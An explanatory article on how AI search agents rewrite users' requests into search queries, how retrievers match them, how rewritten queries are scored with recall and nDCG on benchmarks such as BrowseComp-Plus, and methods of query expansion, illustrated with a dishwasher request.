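# How AI agents rewrite their search queries, and whether the queries still serve the user

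## How a user's request becomes a search query

An AI agent that searches on a user's behalf is a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, with access to a search tool. The user makes a request in ordinary language, and the agent writes its own query for the search tool, reads the results, often searches again, and then answers. Information retrieval, the branch of computer science that studies search, has always had to deal with the difference between what a person wants and what a search system receives. An agent adds another step between the two by rewriting the user's request.

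The Stanford NLP Group's *An example information retrieval problem*, a page of an introductory textbook, distinguishes an information need (the topic someone wants to know more about) from a query (what that person tells the computer to try to communicate the need). A document is relevant if the person finds it valuable for that need, whether or not it repeats the words of the query.

A search through an agent involves four separate things. User intent is what the user wants to find out or get done. The request is what the user writes to the agent, and it expresses only part of the intent. The query is the text the agent sends to the search tool, and the documents are what the tool returns. Failures at different steps can leave the user with the same poor results but need different fixes. For example, someone who asks for a quiet dishwasher may not mention that a baby is asleep in the next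 room. The agent may leave "quiet" out of the query, or the tool may return noisy machines even when the query includes the word.

A request also includes the conversation before it. *Faithful Query Resolution for Conversational Search* (Zerhoudi, Kostric and Mitrović, 2026) gives the example "Which of the aforementioned ones is natural, not pill-based?" Some rewriting is unavoidable because a search engine can do nothing useful with that question until the agent replaces "the aforementioned ones" with the products from earlier in the chat.

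### How a retriever matches a query to documents

The retriever is the system that ranks documents for a query. *A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation* (Bigdeli, Incesu and colleagues, 2026) tested one retriever of each of the three common kinds: BM25, SPLADE and BGE.

BM25 is a lexical retriever, which means that it matches words. It works from an index that lists, for every word, the documents containing it. Carpineto and Romano (2012), in *A Survey of Automatic Query Expansion in Information Retrieval*, write the general form of such a score as

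sim(q, d) = Σ w(t, q) · w(t, d),

where the sum runs over the terms t that occur in both the query q and the document d, and each w is the weight of the term in one of them. A term usually weighs more if it occurs often in the document, and less if many other documents contain it too or if the document is long. A term that the document lacks adds nothing. This is the source of what the field calls the vocabulary problem: a page about a "tv" gets no credit for the query "television". In the same way, a product page that gives a noise level of 44 dB earns nothing for the word "quiet".

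SPLADE is a learned sparse retriever. It uses a neural network to assign weights to words from a large vocabulary for each query or document, with nearly all of the weights at zero. Words that don't occur in the text can also get a positive weight, so a text containing "quiet" may have some weight on "silent" or "noise". The retriever then compares the weighted words of the query with those of each document. Bigdeli and colleagues point out that because SPLADE already adds words, further words from a language model may be redundant or even harmful.

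BGE is a dense retriever. Its neural network turns the query and every document into vectors of the same length, each a list of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. The retriever ranks documents by how close their vectors are to the query's. "Television" and "tv" get similar vectors, which solves much of the vocabulary problem, but a single vector has to represent the whole text, so it can lose detail. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) describes a test in which each short document lists one person's attributes and each query asks for a single attribute. Single-vector models struggled to place even a fifth of the relevant documents in their top hundred results, while BM25 scored almost perfectly.

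The polite phrases and background remarks in a long conversational request give a lexical retriever extra words to match and pull a dense retriever's query vector away from the point. Agents therefore shorten the request, and must judge which words are essential to it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined chats with four commercial assistants, collected from volunteers. Nearly 80% of the users' prompts had more than 20 terms, while almost all of the agents' queries had fewer than 10 to 15.

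The words that express what a user wants can be the hardest to match, especially when they exclude something. Kim, Myung and Han (2026), in *E-SENS*, ran 3,452 queries that each ruled something out, such as a query for the location of one airport "without bringing up" another, against a collection of 90,406 documents. With four different dense models, the excluded document appeared in the top five results for 73% to 89% of the queries. The correct document also appeared there in about 94% of cases. Because the query names the unwanted airport, a document about that airport resembles the query.

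Changing the kind of retriever does not remove the difficulty. *Logical Consistency is Vital* (2025) notes that BM25 and dense retrieval give similar results on queries with a "not" condition. *CoDeR* (2026) explains that BM25 rewards shared words and dense retrieval rewards similar meaning, and documents that break the condition have plenty of both. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated a stricter test, in which two documents differ only in a negation and a model has to rank the right one first for each of two queries. Guessing succeeds 25% of the time, and most of the models in the original study did no better. Newer models did better, and the best were language models that reorder the documents a retriever has fetched, but these still fell short of people.

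Older systems could handle exclusion exactly. The Stanford NLP Group's textbook opens with a search for Shakespeare's plays that contain Brutus and Caesar but not Calpurnia. A Boolean search engine treats "not" as an instruction, so it returns precisely those plays. But it matches words rather than meanings, so excluding "built-in" would also throw out a page that reads "freestanding, cannot be built-in".

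Retrieval systems also often handle numbers poorly. *Numbers Matter! Bringing Quantity-awareness to Retrieval Systems* (2024) gives the example of a search for a car with more than 320 hp, where a result that states 360 "brake horsepower" looks like a match but refers to a different attribute. Neural models also have trouble telling currencies apart, because prices in euros and dollars appear in similar sentences. *NumColBERT* (2026) draws on earlier findings that dense models are weak at comparing numbers, which a price limit requires. A lexical retriever doesn't compare numbers either, so for "under €500" it can match a page that prints "500" and miss one that prints "€449".

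### One request and three queries

Suppose a user asks an agent for "a quiet dishwasher for a 45 cm gap, under €500, not built-in". The request contains four constraints, or conditions that the dishwasher must meet. Here are three queries an agent might send.

| Query | Quiet | 45 cm gap | Under €500 | Not built-in | Added by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| quiet freestanding dishwasher 45 cm under €500 | kept | kept | kept | kept, as "freestanding" | nothing |
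| quiet dishwasher under €500 | kept | dropped | kept | dropped | nothing |
| quiet freestanding dishwasher 45 cm under €500 for small flat | kept | kept | kept | kept, as "freestanding" | a small flat |

The query in the top row drops some words and replaces "not built-in" with "freestanding", the word shops use on their pages, so that "built-in" can't bring up the wrong machines. Including the request's upper limits on width and price may help suitable pages rank well, but it doesn't guarantee that the results meet those limits, so the agent has to check both on each page it reads.

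The query "quiet dishwasher under €500" would suit a user with no other requirements, but it omits this user's need for a freestanding machine that fits the gap. It will return quiet, affordable machines, so nothing in the results will look wrong, even though many of the machines will be too wide or designed to go behind a cupboard door.

The last query keeps all four constraints but changes the request by adding a mention of a small flat. A narrow gap makes a small flat a reasonable guess, but the gap could be in an office kitchen or an awkward corner of a large house. The extra words favour pages about small flats over pages that list suitable machines. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe the same error in a conversation where the user corrects the assistant with "I mean black garlic." A rewriter could turn this into "how to use black garlic in gourmet cooking", although the user had not mentioned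 cooking. They distinguish resolving a request, which fills in what the conversation has already settled, from broadening it, which adds material from elsewhere.

All three rows are examples of reformulation, which is any change from the request, or from an earlier query, to a new query. Expansion is reformulation that keeps the original query and adds text to it. An agent could expand the query in the top row with "slimline" and "low noise", which are other words for things the user asked for. "For small flat" is also a few words at the end of the query, but it adds a new condition. Both kinds of addition look alike, so someone has to compare them with the request to tell which is which.

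Agents also split one request into several queries and send them in parallel, which is called fan-out. For the dishwasher, an agent might send one query for current prices, one for noise measurements and one for the dimensions of particular models. It may then search again based on what it has read. If the first results show that cheap narrow machines tend to be loud, the next query might name a noise level in decibels. The ordered series of queries and results for one request is called a trajectory.

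This makes a single query hard to judge on its own. "Quiet dishwasher under €500" leaves out width and installation type, which does no harm if the agent checks them before recommending anything or if another query in the fan-out covers them, but matters a great deal if the agent takes its recommendation straight from those results. Intent drift is the term for a change after which the search as a whole no longer covers the request.

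### Query drift and what agents changed

Automatic reformulation is decades older than language models. Carpineto and Romano trace the idea of automatic expansion to a 1960 proposal by Maron and Kuhns. According to Azad (2017), Rocchio made expansion prominent in 1971 with relevance feedback, which uses the searcher's judgments of the first results to produce better ones. Later systems often did without these judgments. They treated the top few documents as relevant and took new terms from them. Expansion was attractive because people typed very little. Carpineto and Romano report that the average web query in 2009 was 2.30 words long.

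When those top documents are off the subject, the new terms are too. Mitra, Singhal and Buckley (1998), in *Improving Automatic Query Expansion*, called this effect of blind expansion query drift, and showed that choosing feedback documents more carefully often prevented it. Carpineto and Romano, who credit them with the term, define it as a change in a search's focus caused by improper expansion. Drift can happen even when every added word is sensible. If a system expands "Jennifer Aniston" with "actress" and "movie", a page about another actress that uses both words often may outrank a page about Aniston that uses neither. Drift can also start from a word that fits only one part of the query. The dishwasher request contains the word "gap", and a system that expanded it with "filler" and "sealant" would soon find pages about kitchen trim.

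Most of the studies that Carpineto and Romano reviewed found that the technique improved results on average, by around 10% or more on measures that combine finding the relevant documents with leaving out the irrelevant ones. But it made some searches worse, which is one reason they give for its slow uptake by web search engines at the time. Another is that users might be confused by results that did not contain the words they had typed. This second concern assumes that users look at the results and remember their query. A user who does both would notice an unwanted page of built-in dishwashers and try a different query.

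An agent takes over that work. It writes the query, sends it, reads the documents and decides whether to try again, and the user may see only the final answer. It can also search far more than a person would. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) points out that an agent can read a hundred results and rewrite the same query dozens of times. This uses tokens (the units of text by which providers charge for language models) rather than a person's attention and patience. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) describes how search systems now receive a mix of queries from people and agents.

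People who run search systems used to learn from clicks which results had been useful, but an agent's search produces no clicks because software reads the results directly. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14.44 million search requests from agents without click data. The log also lacked the prompts on the agent's side, and the first visible query in a session was often already a reformulation. A search company with only this kind of log can see that an agent looked for "quiet dishwasher under €500", but not that the user needed it to fit a 45 cm gap.

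We can ask whether a rewritten query finds better documents than the user's own words would have. We can also ask whether those documents are better for the user with the 45 cm gap or for the person or program grading the results.

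## How a rewritten query is scored

To compare a rewritten query with the user's own words, researchers run both over the same documents and check the results against grades assigned in advance. They use a test collection, which consists of a fixed set of documents, a written statement of each information need, and relevance judgements, the grades that record how well a document meets a need. Only the query changes between runs, so a difference in score comes from the query. By contrast, Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CMASS* that pages and rankings on the live web change, so an agent's score can change even when the agent stays the same.

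The statement of need gives the assessors, who do the grading, a rule to follow. For the dishwasher, the statement might read: "The user needs a quiet freestanding dishwasher that fits a 45 cm gap and costs less than €500. A page is relevant if it helps the user choose or buy one."

Assessors can't read every document in a large collection. The web-search collection in Bigdeli and colleagues' study of query rewriting holds 8,841,823 passages, and an assessor reading one a minute, day and night, would take almost 17 years to judge them all for a single need. Organisers therefore use pooling. They run several search systems on each need, merge the top results into a pool, and have assessors grade only the pool. The method became standard at TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Documents outside the pool stay unjudged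 and count as irrelevant in the usual scores.

Bigdeli and colleagues scored ten rewriting methods on nine such collections, the smallest with 5,183 documents. Each method rewrote a query from the collection, a retriever ran the rewritten query, and the existing grades for the original query determined the score. If a rewrite added a new topic, pages on that topic counted toward the score only if they also met the original need.

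### Recall and nDCG

That study reported two scores, and most others use them too. Recall is a simple share:

recall@k = (relevant documents in the top k) / (all known relevant documents).

The other score, nDCG, also takes account of grades and order. It starts from discounted cumulative gain, which adds up the value of each result after reducing it according to rank:

DCG@k = Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for i = 1 to k,

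where gᵢ is the gain of the document at rank i. The first result counts in full, the second at 0.63 of its gain, the third at 0.50, the fourth at 0.43 and the fifth at 0.39. Dividing by the DCG of the best possible ordering puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1:

nDCG@k = DCG@k / (DCG@k of the best possible ordering).

The gain can be the grade itself, which is called linear gain. A common alternative is exponential gain, which raises 2 to the power of the grade and subtracts 1 (Huo, Parry and colleagues, 2026, *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search*). A page with grade 3 is then worth 7, and a page with grade 1 is still worth 1.

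Suppose the collection contains three relevant pages for the dishwasher request. A shop page for a freestanding 45 cm machine at €449, with its noise level, has grade 3. A comparison of narrow freestanding machines with prices but no noise levels has grade 2. A long round-up of quiet dishwashers, with one suitable machine far down the page, has grade 1. With linear gains, the best possible ordering has a DCG of 3 + 2 × 0.63 + 1 × 0.50 = 4.76.

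The user's own words return pages with grades 0, 2, 0, 3, 0. Their DCG is 2 × 0.63 + 3 × 0.43 = 2.55, and dividing by the ideal DCG of 4.76 gives an nDCG@5 of 0.54. The table compares this score with those of two rewrites, with the results of all three queries graded against the user's request.

| Query | Grades of the top five | Recall@5 | nDCG@5, linear gain | nDCG@5, exponential gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
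| the user's own words | 0, 2, 0, 3, 0 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| quiet freestanding dishwasher 45 cm under €500 | 2, 3, 0, 1, 0 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| best quiet dishwashers 2026 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

The choice of gain function doesn't change the order of the three queries here, but it does change their nDCG scores, so scores from different studies can't be compared without checking which gain function each study used.

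Recall@5 would stay at 1.00 if the good rewrite put its three relevant pages in third, fourth and fifth place. nDCG@5 would fall, but it doesn't count pages below fifth place. Neither score records why a page received a 0. A machine that is too wide counts the same as one that costs €900, so a developer who wants to know which constraint the query lost has to grade each constraint separately.

An average score can also hide the queries that rewriting made worse. One of the collections that Bigdeli and colleagues used has only 43 queries. Even there, if a rewriting method cut one query's nDCG from 0.9 to 0.1, the average would drop by less than 0.02, and a few small gains on other queries would offset the drop. Anyone testing a rewriter should therefore also count the queries it made worse.

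### Grading against the request or against the query

"Best quiet dishwashers 2026" is a poor query for this user, but an assessor who sees only the query can't know that. The assessor gives a 3 to each of the first two results, which are good, recent reviews of quiet machines, and a 2 to the round-up in third place. The grades are now 3, 3, 2, 0, 0. If the collection has nothing better for that query, nDCG@5 is a perfect 1.00, compared with 0.11 when the same five pages were graded against the user's request.

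Both scores use the same documents and formula. The higher one measures how well the retriever's results match the query, and the lower one measures how well they meet the user's request. Evaluators can easily report the higher score when they mean to report the lower one. This happens whenever they take queries from a search log, where the user's request is often missing, and grade each result list against the query that produced it.

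Grading against the query is still the right way to compare retrievers, because the query is all they receive. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues mention a benchmark, Q2D-Web, that tests retrievers on queries agents have already reformulated but doesn't check whether the agent ends up with a correct answer. A retriever could do very well on such a test even if the agent had already dropped the user's width limit from the queries.

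Grading every query against the whole request can undervalue useful pages when the agent splits the request. One query in a fan-out may be only for the measured noise of a particular model, and the best result is a laboratory page that gives the figure but not the price or width. An assessor looking for a page that meets all four constraints would mark it down, although the agent needs it. The assessor can instead check whether each page supports any part of what the request requires, and then whether the queries together covered all the parts.

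### Pages that nobody has judged

A rewritten query is meant to find pages that the original query missed. Those are also the pages that earlier systems are least likely to have added to the pool of pages that were judged for relevance.

Suppose another rewrite ranks a newly listed machine first, followed by the known pages in the order 3, 2, 0, 1. The new page is a perfect match, but no pooled system had found it, so it has no grade. The scoring program counts it as a 0, which makes the order 0, 3, 2, 0, 1 and gives an nDCG@5 of 0.69, well below the earlier rewrite's 0.91. If an assessor then gives the new page a 3, the score rises to 0.99. The scores of other queries also change, because there are now four relevant pages to find. The score for the user's own words drops from 0.54 to 0.40, even though the results are the same.

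Grading the missing pages is the best remedy, but it's laborious and has to be repeated for every new system. It also favours the systems that take part. In *CMASS*, a set of 423 questions over 553 million web documents, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues added documents retrieved by the three agents they were testing, and they acknowledge that this gives those agents an advantage over later retrievers. To limit the work, they judged a pooled document only if it matched phrase patterns drawn from documents already known to be relevant. This can exclude relevant pages that use different wording, which a good reformulation is supposed to find.

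An easier remedy is to remove unjudged pages from the list before scoring. In the example this gives 0.99, which is correct if the page in first place is the perfect match. If that page is for a built-in machine, the method still gives 0.99, but the correct score is 0.69. A language model can also supply the missing grades, though it will make some errors. With any of these methods, it helps to report the share of each query's top results that had no grade. The comparison isn't fair if that share is 5% for the original query and 40% for the rewrite.

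It can be hard to tell how much of a low score comes from missing judgements. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) enlarged the collection in *BrowseComp-Plus*, a benchmark for agents that research hard questions, from 100,195 documents to 9,771,311. Recall@5 for their best dense retriever fell from 14.5% to 11.6%. The added documents had no judgements, so some of the new results may have been useful pages counted as irrelevant. But an agent built on the model Qwen3-32B, using the same retriever, also answered fewer questions correctly with the larger collection (7.11%, down from 10.36%), so at least part of the fall in recall seems to have been real.

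### Scoring a series of searches

An agent that sends ten queries gets ten nDCG scores, but their average is a poor measure of how well the whole search worked. If the agent sends nearly the same good query ten times, every query scores high, though nine of them find almost nothing new. An agent that splits the request well across ten queries may get a modest score on each and still find everything it needs.

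Huo and colleagues deal with this by treating the search as a sequence of decisions. At any moment the system has some ranked lists, a record of how far it has read down each, and whatever it has learned from the documents so far. It can take one of two actions. "Select" reads the next unread document in an existing list, skipping any that the system has already read elsewhere. "Spawn" creates a new list, usually by sending a new query, and reads its first document. The rule that chooses between the actions is called a policy. Every step reads exactly one document and earns a reward, and the score for the search is

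Σ w(t) · r(t),

where r(t) is the reward at step t and w(t) is the weight given to that step.

Two familiar scores, DCG and recall, are special cases of this sum. The sum is DCG if a system sends one query and reads down the list, with the gain as the reward and 1 / log₂(t + 1) as the weight. For recall, the reward is 1 for each relevant document, and the weight is 1 until a reading budget runs out and 0 afterwards. Dividing that sum by the number of known relevant documents gives recall within the budget.

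Suppose the dishwasher agent can read only three documents. If it reads down the results for the user's own words, the grades are 0, 2, 0 and it finds one of the three relevant pages. If it instead sends the good rewrite after the first useless page, the grades are 0, 2, 3 and it finds two. The score now reflects whether and when the agent rewrites the query, as well as how it words the new one. Pages the agent has already read add nothing to the score if a repeated query returns them.

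Huo and colleagues combined four policies with four retrieval set-ups on one of the TREC web-search collections. A small language model judged documents during the search, and official human grades determined the final score. Each search could read only as many documents as the query had known relevant ones. The best combination wrote a batch of reformulations at the start, ran them with the learned sparse retriever SPLADE, and kept returning to whichever list had just produced a relevant document. It did clearly better than every policy that relied on BM25 alone. When the researchers instead let each search run until it met a set number of irrelevant documents in a row, this policy again found the most relevant documents with each retriever, but partly because it read for longer. Which policy is best can therefore depend on how heavily the evaluation penalizes extra reading.

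The framework counts each document judged as one unit of effort, whatever its length, and treats the effort of running queries as negligible. Setting the budget in the main experiment requires knowing how many relevant documents exist, which is possible in a test collection but not for an agent at work. In the form used for these experiments, the score also doesn't reflect whether the agent understood what it read, or whether two relevant pages supplied the same fact. Huo and colleagues note that the framework could reward each new piece of information instead of each relevant document. For the dishwasher, it would then count a machine's width once and its noise level once, however many pages repeat them.

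### Evidence and answers on BrowseComp-Plus

BrowseComp-Plus lets researchers score the documents and the answer together. Its questions come from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 puzzles that each give several clues to one short answer. A question might describe a person by five characteristics and ask for the name. BrowseComp uses the live web and supplies only questions and answers, so Chen and colleagues had to find the evidence. They asked OpenAI's o3 model for web pages that supported each clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours marking the passages that justified the clues, checking that the documents together were enough to answer the question, and looking for replacements when they weren't enough. After this process, 830 questions remained.

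To make the search difficult, the researchers also had a language model break each question into about seven simpler queries, ran these through Google, and added the results as distractors. Each question has an average of 6.1 evidence documents. A document counts as evidence if it supports at least one clue, even if it has nothing to do with the others, so the laboratory page with the noise figure would count. On average, 2.9 of the evidence documents are also "gold" documents, from which a reader can get the final answer.

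Recall on this benchmark covers the whole trajectory. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, write it in terms of sets. If R₁, R₂ and so on are the evidence documents returned by each search, and E is all the evidence for the question, then

Cₖ = R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₖ, and coverage after k searches = |Cₖ| / |E|.

The value of search k is the number of evidence pages in Cₖ that were not in Cₖ₋₁. Suppose the dishwasher request has four evidence pages, one each for price, width, noise and installation type. The first query finds the price and width pages, so it adds 2. The second finds the same two pages and adds 0. The third finds the noise page and adds 1, which brings coverage to 3/4. Across the six agents in the study, the share of searches that added no new evidence ranged from 77.5% to 93.6%.

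The launch results show how much the agent's own queries contribute. When Chen and colleagues sent each full question to BM25 as a single query, the top 100 results contained 4.7% of the evidence. GPT-5 used the same retriever but sent about 23 queries per question and received five results for each. It saw roughly the same number of results in total but found 61.7% of the evidence. Part of the advantage comes from reading one set of results before writing the next query, and part from what GPT-5 already knew.

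Coverage is also closely related to accuracy. When Liu and colleagues gave all six agents the same retriever, the correlation between the two was 0.99. Six data points are weak evidence, but a comparison within questions supports the result. On 366 questions, some agents retrieved a gold document and others did not. Agents answered correctly 73.8% of the time when they retrieved one and 2.2% of the time when they did not.

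A document can count as found without giving the agent what it needs. Search results in both studies contained only the first 512 tokens of each document, and Chen and colleagues calculate that for 13.5% of the questions, no gold document has the answer in that opening text. The grades also apply to whole documents, so, as *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) notes, they don't carry over directly to a collection split into passages. Agents can also fail to use what they retrieve. Liu and colleagues call a wrong answer a retrieval gap if the agent retrieved no gold document, and a utilisation gap if it retrieved at least one. For five of the six agents, retrieval gaps made up between 51.6% and 64.1% of the errors, and better queries could help with those. Utilisation gaps call mostly for better reading and reasoning, although in some cases the agent had found only part of the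 gold evidence.

Counting documents can also make a sufficient search look poor. In a large collection, many pages state the same fact, and an agent needs only one of them. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues therefore also measured what share of the separate facts behind an answer had support in at least one retrieved document. On one set of questions, GPT-6.1 Sol retrieved 17.2% of the known relevant documents, but these supported 90.2% of the facts. Even this measure doesn't always rank agents in order of accuracy. On another set, the much smaller Qwen 3.5 9B covered 85.8% of the facts and answered 57.4% of the questions correctly, while GPT-6.1 Sol covered 79.7% and answered 94.1% correctly. GPT-6.1 Sol could answer 86.8% of that set without searching.

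Any score based on the final answer has a serious problem, because a model may answer from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that models without any tools answered up to 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. When the researchers gave models a working search tool but removed every document that supported the answer, average accuracy fell to 6.2%, from 26.1% without tools. An agent that searches and finds nothing may therefore abandon an answer it would have given from memory. Liu and colleagues take the 2.2% in their study as a limit on how often their agents could have answered from memory, but the agents may have known more answers than that. To separate search from memory, an evaluator can run the same questions with the tools switched off and report both results.

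### Current results and what they cost

In August 2025 the best agent in the launch study, GPT-5 with a dense retriever, answered 70.12% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly. In *CORE*, Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) report 94.94% for GPT-5.4, with 94.47% of the evidence retrieved, which is the best result they know of. Both studies used a language model to compare each answer with the reference answer, but the launch study used GPT-4.1 and *CORE* used GPT-5.5. *Self-Evolving Search Index* (2026) gives Qwen3-32B as the judge in the official procedure. The choice of judge probably doesn't explain such a large gap, but a difference of a point or two between papers may mean nothing.

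Agents have little left to gain on the benchmark. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence documents directly, it answered 93.49% of the questions correctly. Larger collections remain much harder. The agent that scored 94.94% reached 51.29% on 232 questions over 6 million Wikipedia articles, and 68.42% on 57 questions over 553 million web documents. The questions also differ, so size alone doesn't explain the drop. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) argues that a collection of about 100,000 documents makes search easier, because developers can fit their systems to a limited pool of evidence and fewer wrong pages look convincing.

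A high score may also be due to the harness rather than the queries. The harness is the software that carries out an agent's searches and decides how much of each result the model receives. Vuong and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 with three harnesses on the same questions and document index, and accuracy was 84.70%, 91.45% and 94.94%. Comparing two ways of writing queries therefore requires keeping both the harness and the retriever the same.

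The same runs show why the number of searches is a poor measure of cost. With the harness that scored lowest, GPT-5.4 averaged 4.5 searches per question, each returning about 26,000 tokens of text. With the harness that scored highest, it averaged 16.8 searches, each returning about 3,400 tokens. The agent that searched least therefore took in roughly 118,000 tokens of results per question, about twice as many as the agent that searched most. *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (2026) reports the average cost per question in US dollars alongside accuracy and tool calls. A dollar figure is easier to compare with a budget, but it changes whenever a provider changes its prices.

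An evaluator could score the dishwasher request for coverage and cost in the same way, but accuracy is harder to define. Every BrowseComp-Plus question has one short reference answer, while several dishwashers might suit this user, and the right choice may depend on something the request left out, such as how quiet the machine must be for a baby to sleep. The evaluator would have to check instead whether the recommended machine meets each stated constraint, and that check would still cover only what the user wrote.

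## How to rewrite or expand a single query

Suppose an agent has turned the dishwasher request into the query "quiet freestanding dishwasher 45 cm under €500". The query covers all four constraints, but a shop page for a suitable machine may use "slimline" instead of "45 cm", "44 dB" instead of "quiet", and "€449" instead of "under €500". Expansion adds words that such a page is likely to contain. The methods differ mainly in where they get those words.

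### Keywords from a language model

The simplest method asks a language model for related search terms and appends them to the query. In the versions that Bigdeli and colleagues compared, Query2Keyword calls the model once, GenQR calls it five times, and GenQREnsemble calls it ten times, with a differently worded instruction each time.

For the dishwasher, the model might suggest "slimline", "low noise", "decibels" and "integrated". The first three help BM25 find pages that describe a narrow, quiet machine in different words from the query. "Integrated" hurts the search because shops use it for built-in machines, which the user doesn't want. A list of keywords has no grammar, so it can't express what the user wants to avoid.

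Query2Keyword goes back to a 2023 paper by Jagerman, Zhuang and colleagues. *Query Expansion by Prompting Large Language Models* compared eight prompts using BM25, with five copies of the original query placed before the model's output so that a long output would not outweigh the query. With the 20-billion-parameter model Flan-UL2, keywords raised recall@1000 only from 0.878 to 0.880 on MS MARCO, the web-search collection that also supplies the passages for the TREC DL tests. A prompt that asked the model to answer the query and explain its reasoning reached 0.906, perhaps because the longer text contained more useful words.

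### An invented passage

*Query2doc* (Wang, Yang and Wei, 2023) instead prompts the model to write a whole passage that answers the query, and includes four examples in the prompt. For the dishwasher, the model might write: "This freestanding slimline dishwasher is 45 cm wide, runs at 44 dB and costs €449. It holds nine place settings." The passage is useful even if no such machine exists, because it resembles a page that would answer the query. But it may also contain a guess at the answer, which causes problems discussed in the section on gaming.

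For BM25, Query2doc combines the two texts as

q⁺ = concat(q × 5, d′),

where q is the original query, q × 5 means five copies of it, and d′ is the invented passage. For a dense retriever, the new query is one copy of q, a separator and then d′.

The copies help offset the passage's greater length. The dishwasher query has seven words, so next to a 90-word passage it would make up only 7% of the text. Five copies raise that to 28%. BM25 ignores word order, so the repetition only gives "freestanding" and the other original words more weight.

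Wang and colleagues also tested the query and the passage separately. On TREC DL 2019 with BM25, nDCG@10 was 0.512 for the original query, 0.487 for the passage and 0.662 for the two together. The passage adds vocabulary that the query lacks, while the query keeps the search on its subject when the passage drifts off topic or contains errors. The original query also preserves the user's constraints if the model gets them wrong, for example by inventing a machine that is 60 cm wide when the user asked for a different width.

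MUGI, which Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Exploring the Best Practices of Query Expansion with Large Language Models*, generates five passages. A fixed number of copies no longer suits every case, so MUGI calculates it from the lengths:

λ = ⌊(len(r₁) + … + len(rₙ)) / (β · len(q))⌋,

where r₁ to rₙ are the passages, λ is the number of copies, and the brackets mean rounding down. Zhang and colleagues set β to 4. Five passages of 90 words make 450 words, and 450 / (4 × 7) is just over 16, so MUGI repeats the dishwasher query 16 times. The original words then make up about a fifth of the text. With β at 4 this share stays close to a fifth whatever the length of the passages, apart from the rounding.

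Several generated passages are more likely than one to contain the word a relevant page uses. Zhang and colleagues took the rarest words from passages that human assessors had given the top grade, and found that the generated passages contained far more of these words than the original queries did. Results improved as they added generated passages, up to about five.

HyDE, short for Hypothetical Document Embeddings, uses invented passages with a dense retriever. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, designed it for cases where nobody has labelled examples of queries and relevant documents. Without such examples, a dense model has little basis for matching a short question to a long answer, but it can still tell when two documents are alike. HyDE therefore turns each invented passage into a vector and averages the vectors, with the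 original query as one more member of the average:

v = [f(d̂₁) + … + f(d̂_N) + f(q)] / (N + 1).

Here f is the model that turns text into vectors, d̂₁ to d̂_N are the invented passages, and v is the vector that the retriever compares with the real documents. With five passages, the query contributes one sixth of v. If one passage gives the noise level as 44 dB and another as 39 dB, the average mostly keeps what they share, which is the description of a quiet, narrow dishwasher. Gao and colleagues also expect f to filter out many of the false details, because it compresses each passage into a single vector.

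With Contriever, a dense model trained without labelled examples, HyDE raised nDCG@10 on TREC DL 2019 from 0.445 to 0.613. A version of Contriever trained on labelled examples scored 0.621 without HyDE. Passages generated by the largest language model tested, a GPT-3 model, raised that score to 0.674, but passages from the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 lowered it to 0.602. A stronger retriever therefore needs better passages to improve.

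### Text from the first results

A system can also take new words from the top documents of a first search rather than from a model's memory, as expansion methods did long before language models. RM3 is the classical example, and researchers still use it as a baseline. It weights each word by how often it occurs in the top documents, then adds the highest-weighted words to the original query. It needs no language model, but it is prone to query drift. For example, if half of the first results for the dishwasher are built-in machines, RM3 may well add "integrated".

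Bigdeli and colleagues tested RM3 with BM25. On TREC DL 2019, it raised nDCG@10 only from 0.506 to 0.522. On DL-HARD, a set of difficult web queries, recall@1000 rose from 0.681 to 0.716 while nDCG@10 fell from 0.285 to 0.251, so RM3 retrieved more of the relevant passages but ranked some of them lower. Jagerman and colleagues found the same trade-off on MS MARCO with three other classical feedback methods.

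LameR shows a language model the query and the top ten documents from a first search, then asks for five rewrites. The model can pick up "slimline" and "dB" from real shop pages and ignore the page about a 60 cm machine. But Zhang and colleagues note that LameR depends heavily on the quality of the first search. If that search returns only built-in machines, the model has little else to use.

CSQE expands a query with both retrieved sentences and a passage written by a language model. *Query Expansion in the Age of Pre-trained and Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, explains that the model writes the passage from its own knowledge and picks out the sentences in the first results that are relevant to the query. A poor first search or a mistaken passage then does less harm, because the expanded query still contains text from the other source.

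The survey describes another combination, GenPRF, which mixes word weights rather than text. The weight of a word w in the new query is

p(w) = k₁ · p₁(w) + k₂ · p₂(w), with k₁ + k₂ = 1,

where p₁ is the weight from RM3 and p₂ is the weight from feedback that uses generated text. If "slimline" has a weight of 0.02 in one and 0.06 in the other, equal mixing gives it 0.04. A word that only one source suggests loses half its weight.

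Showing a model real documents helps most with the order of the top results. When Jagerman and colleagues added the top three documents to the prompt that asks for reasoning, nDCG@10 with Flan-UL2 rose from 0.249 to 0.269, but recall@1000 fell from 0.906 to 0.893. They suggest that the documents keep the model from making errors but also narrow the range of words it produces.

### Learned rewriting patterns

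The methods described so far leave the model to decide what kind of change a query needs. In *ReFormeR*, Bigdeli, Incesu and colleagues (2026) made that decision a separate step. They took 10,000 pairs of queries from MS MARCO in which the second version ranked a relevant passage first. A language model described what had changed in each pair and merged the descriptions into ten patterns, including "clarify subject", "contextual restriction", "location specification" and "purpose specification".

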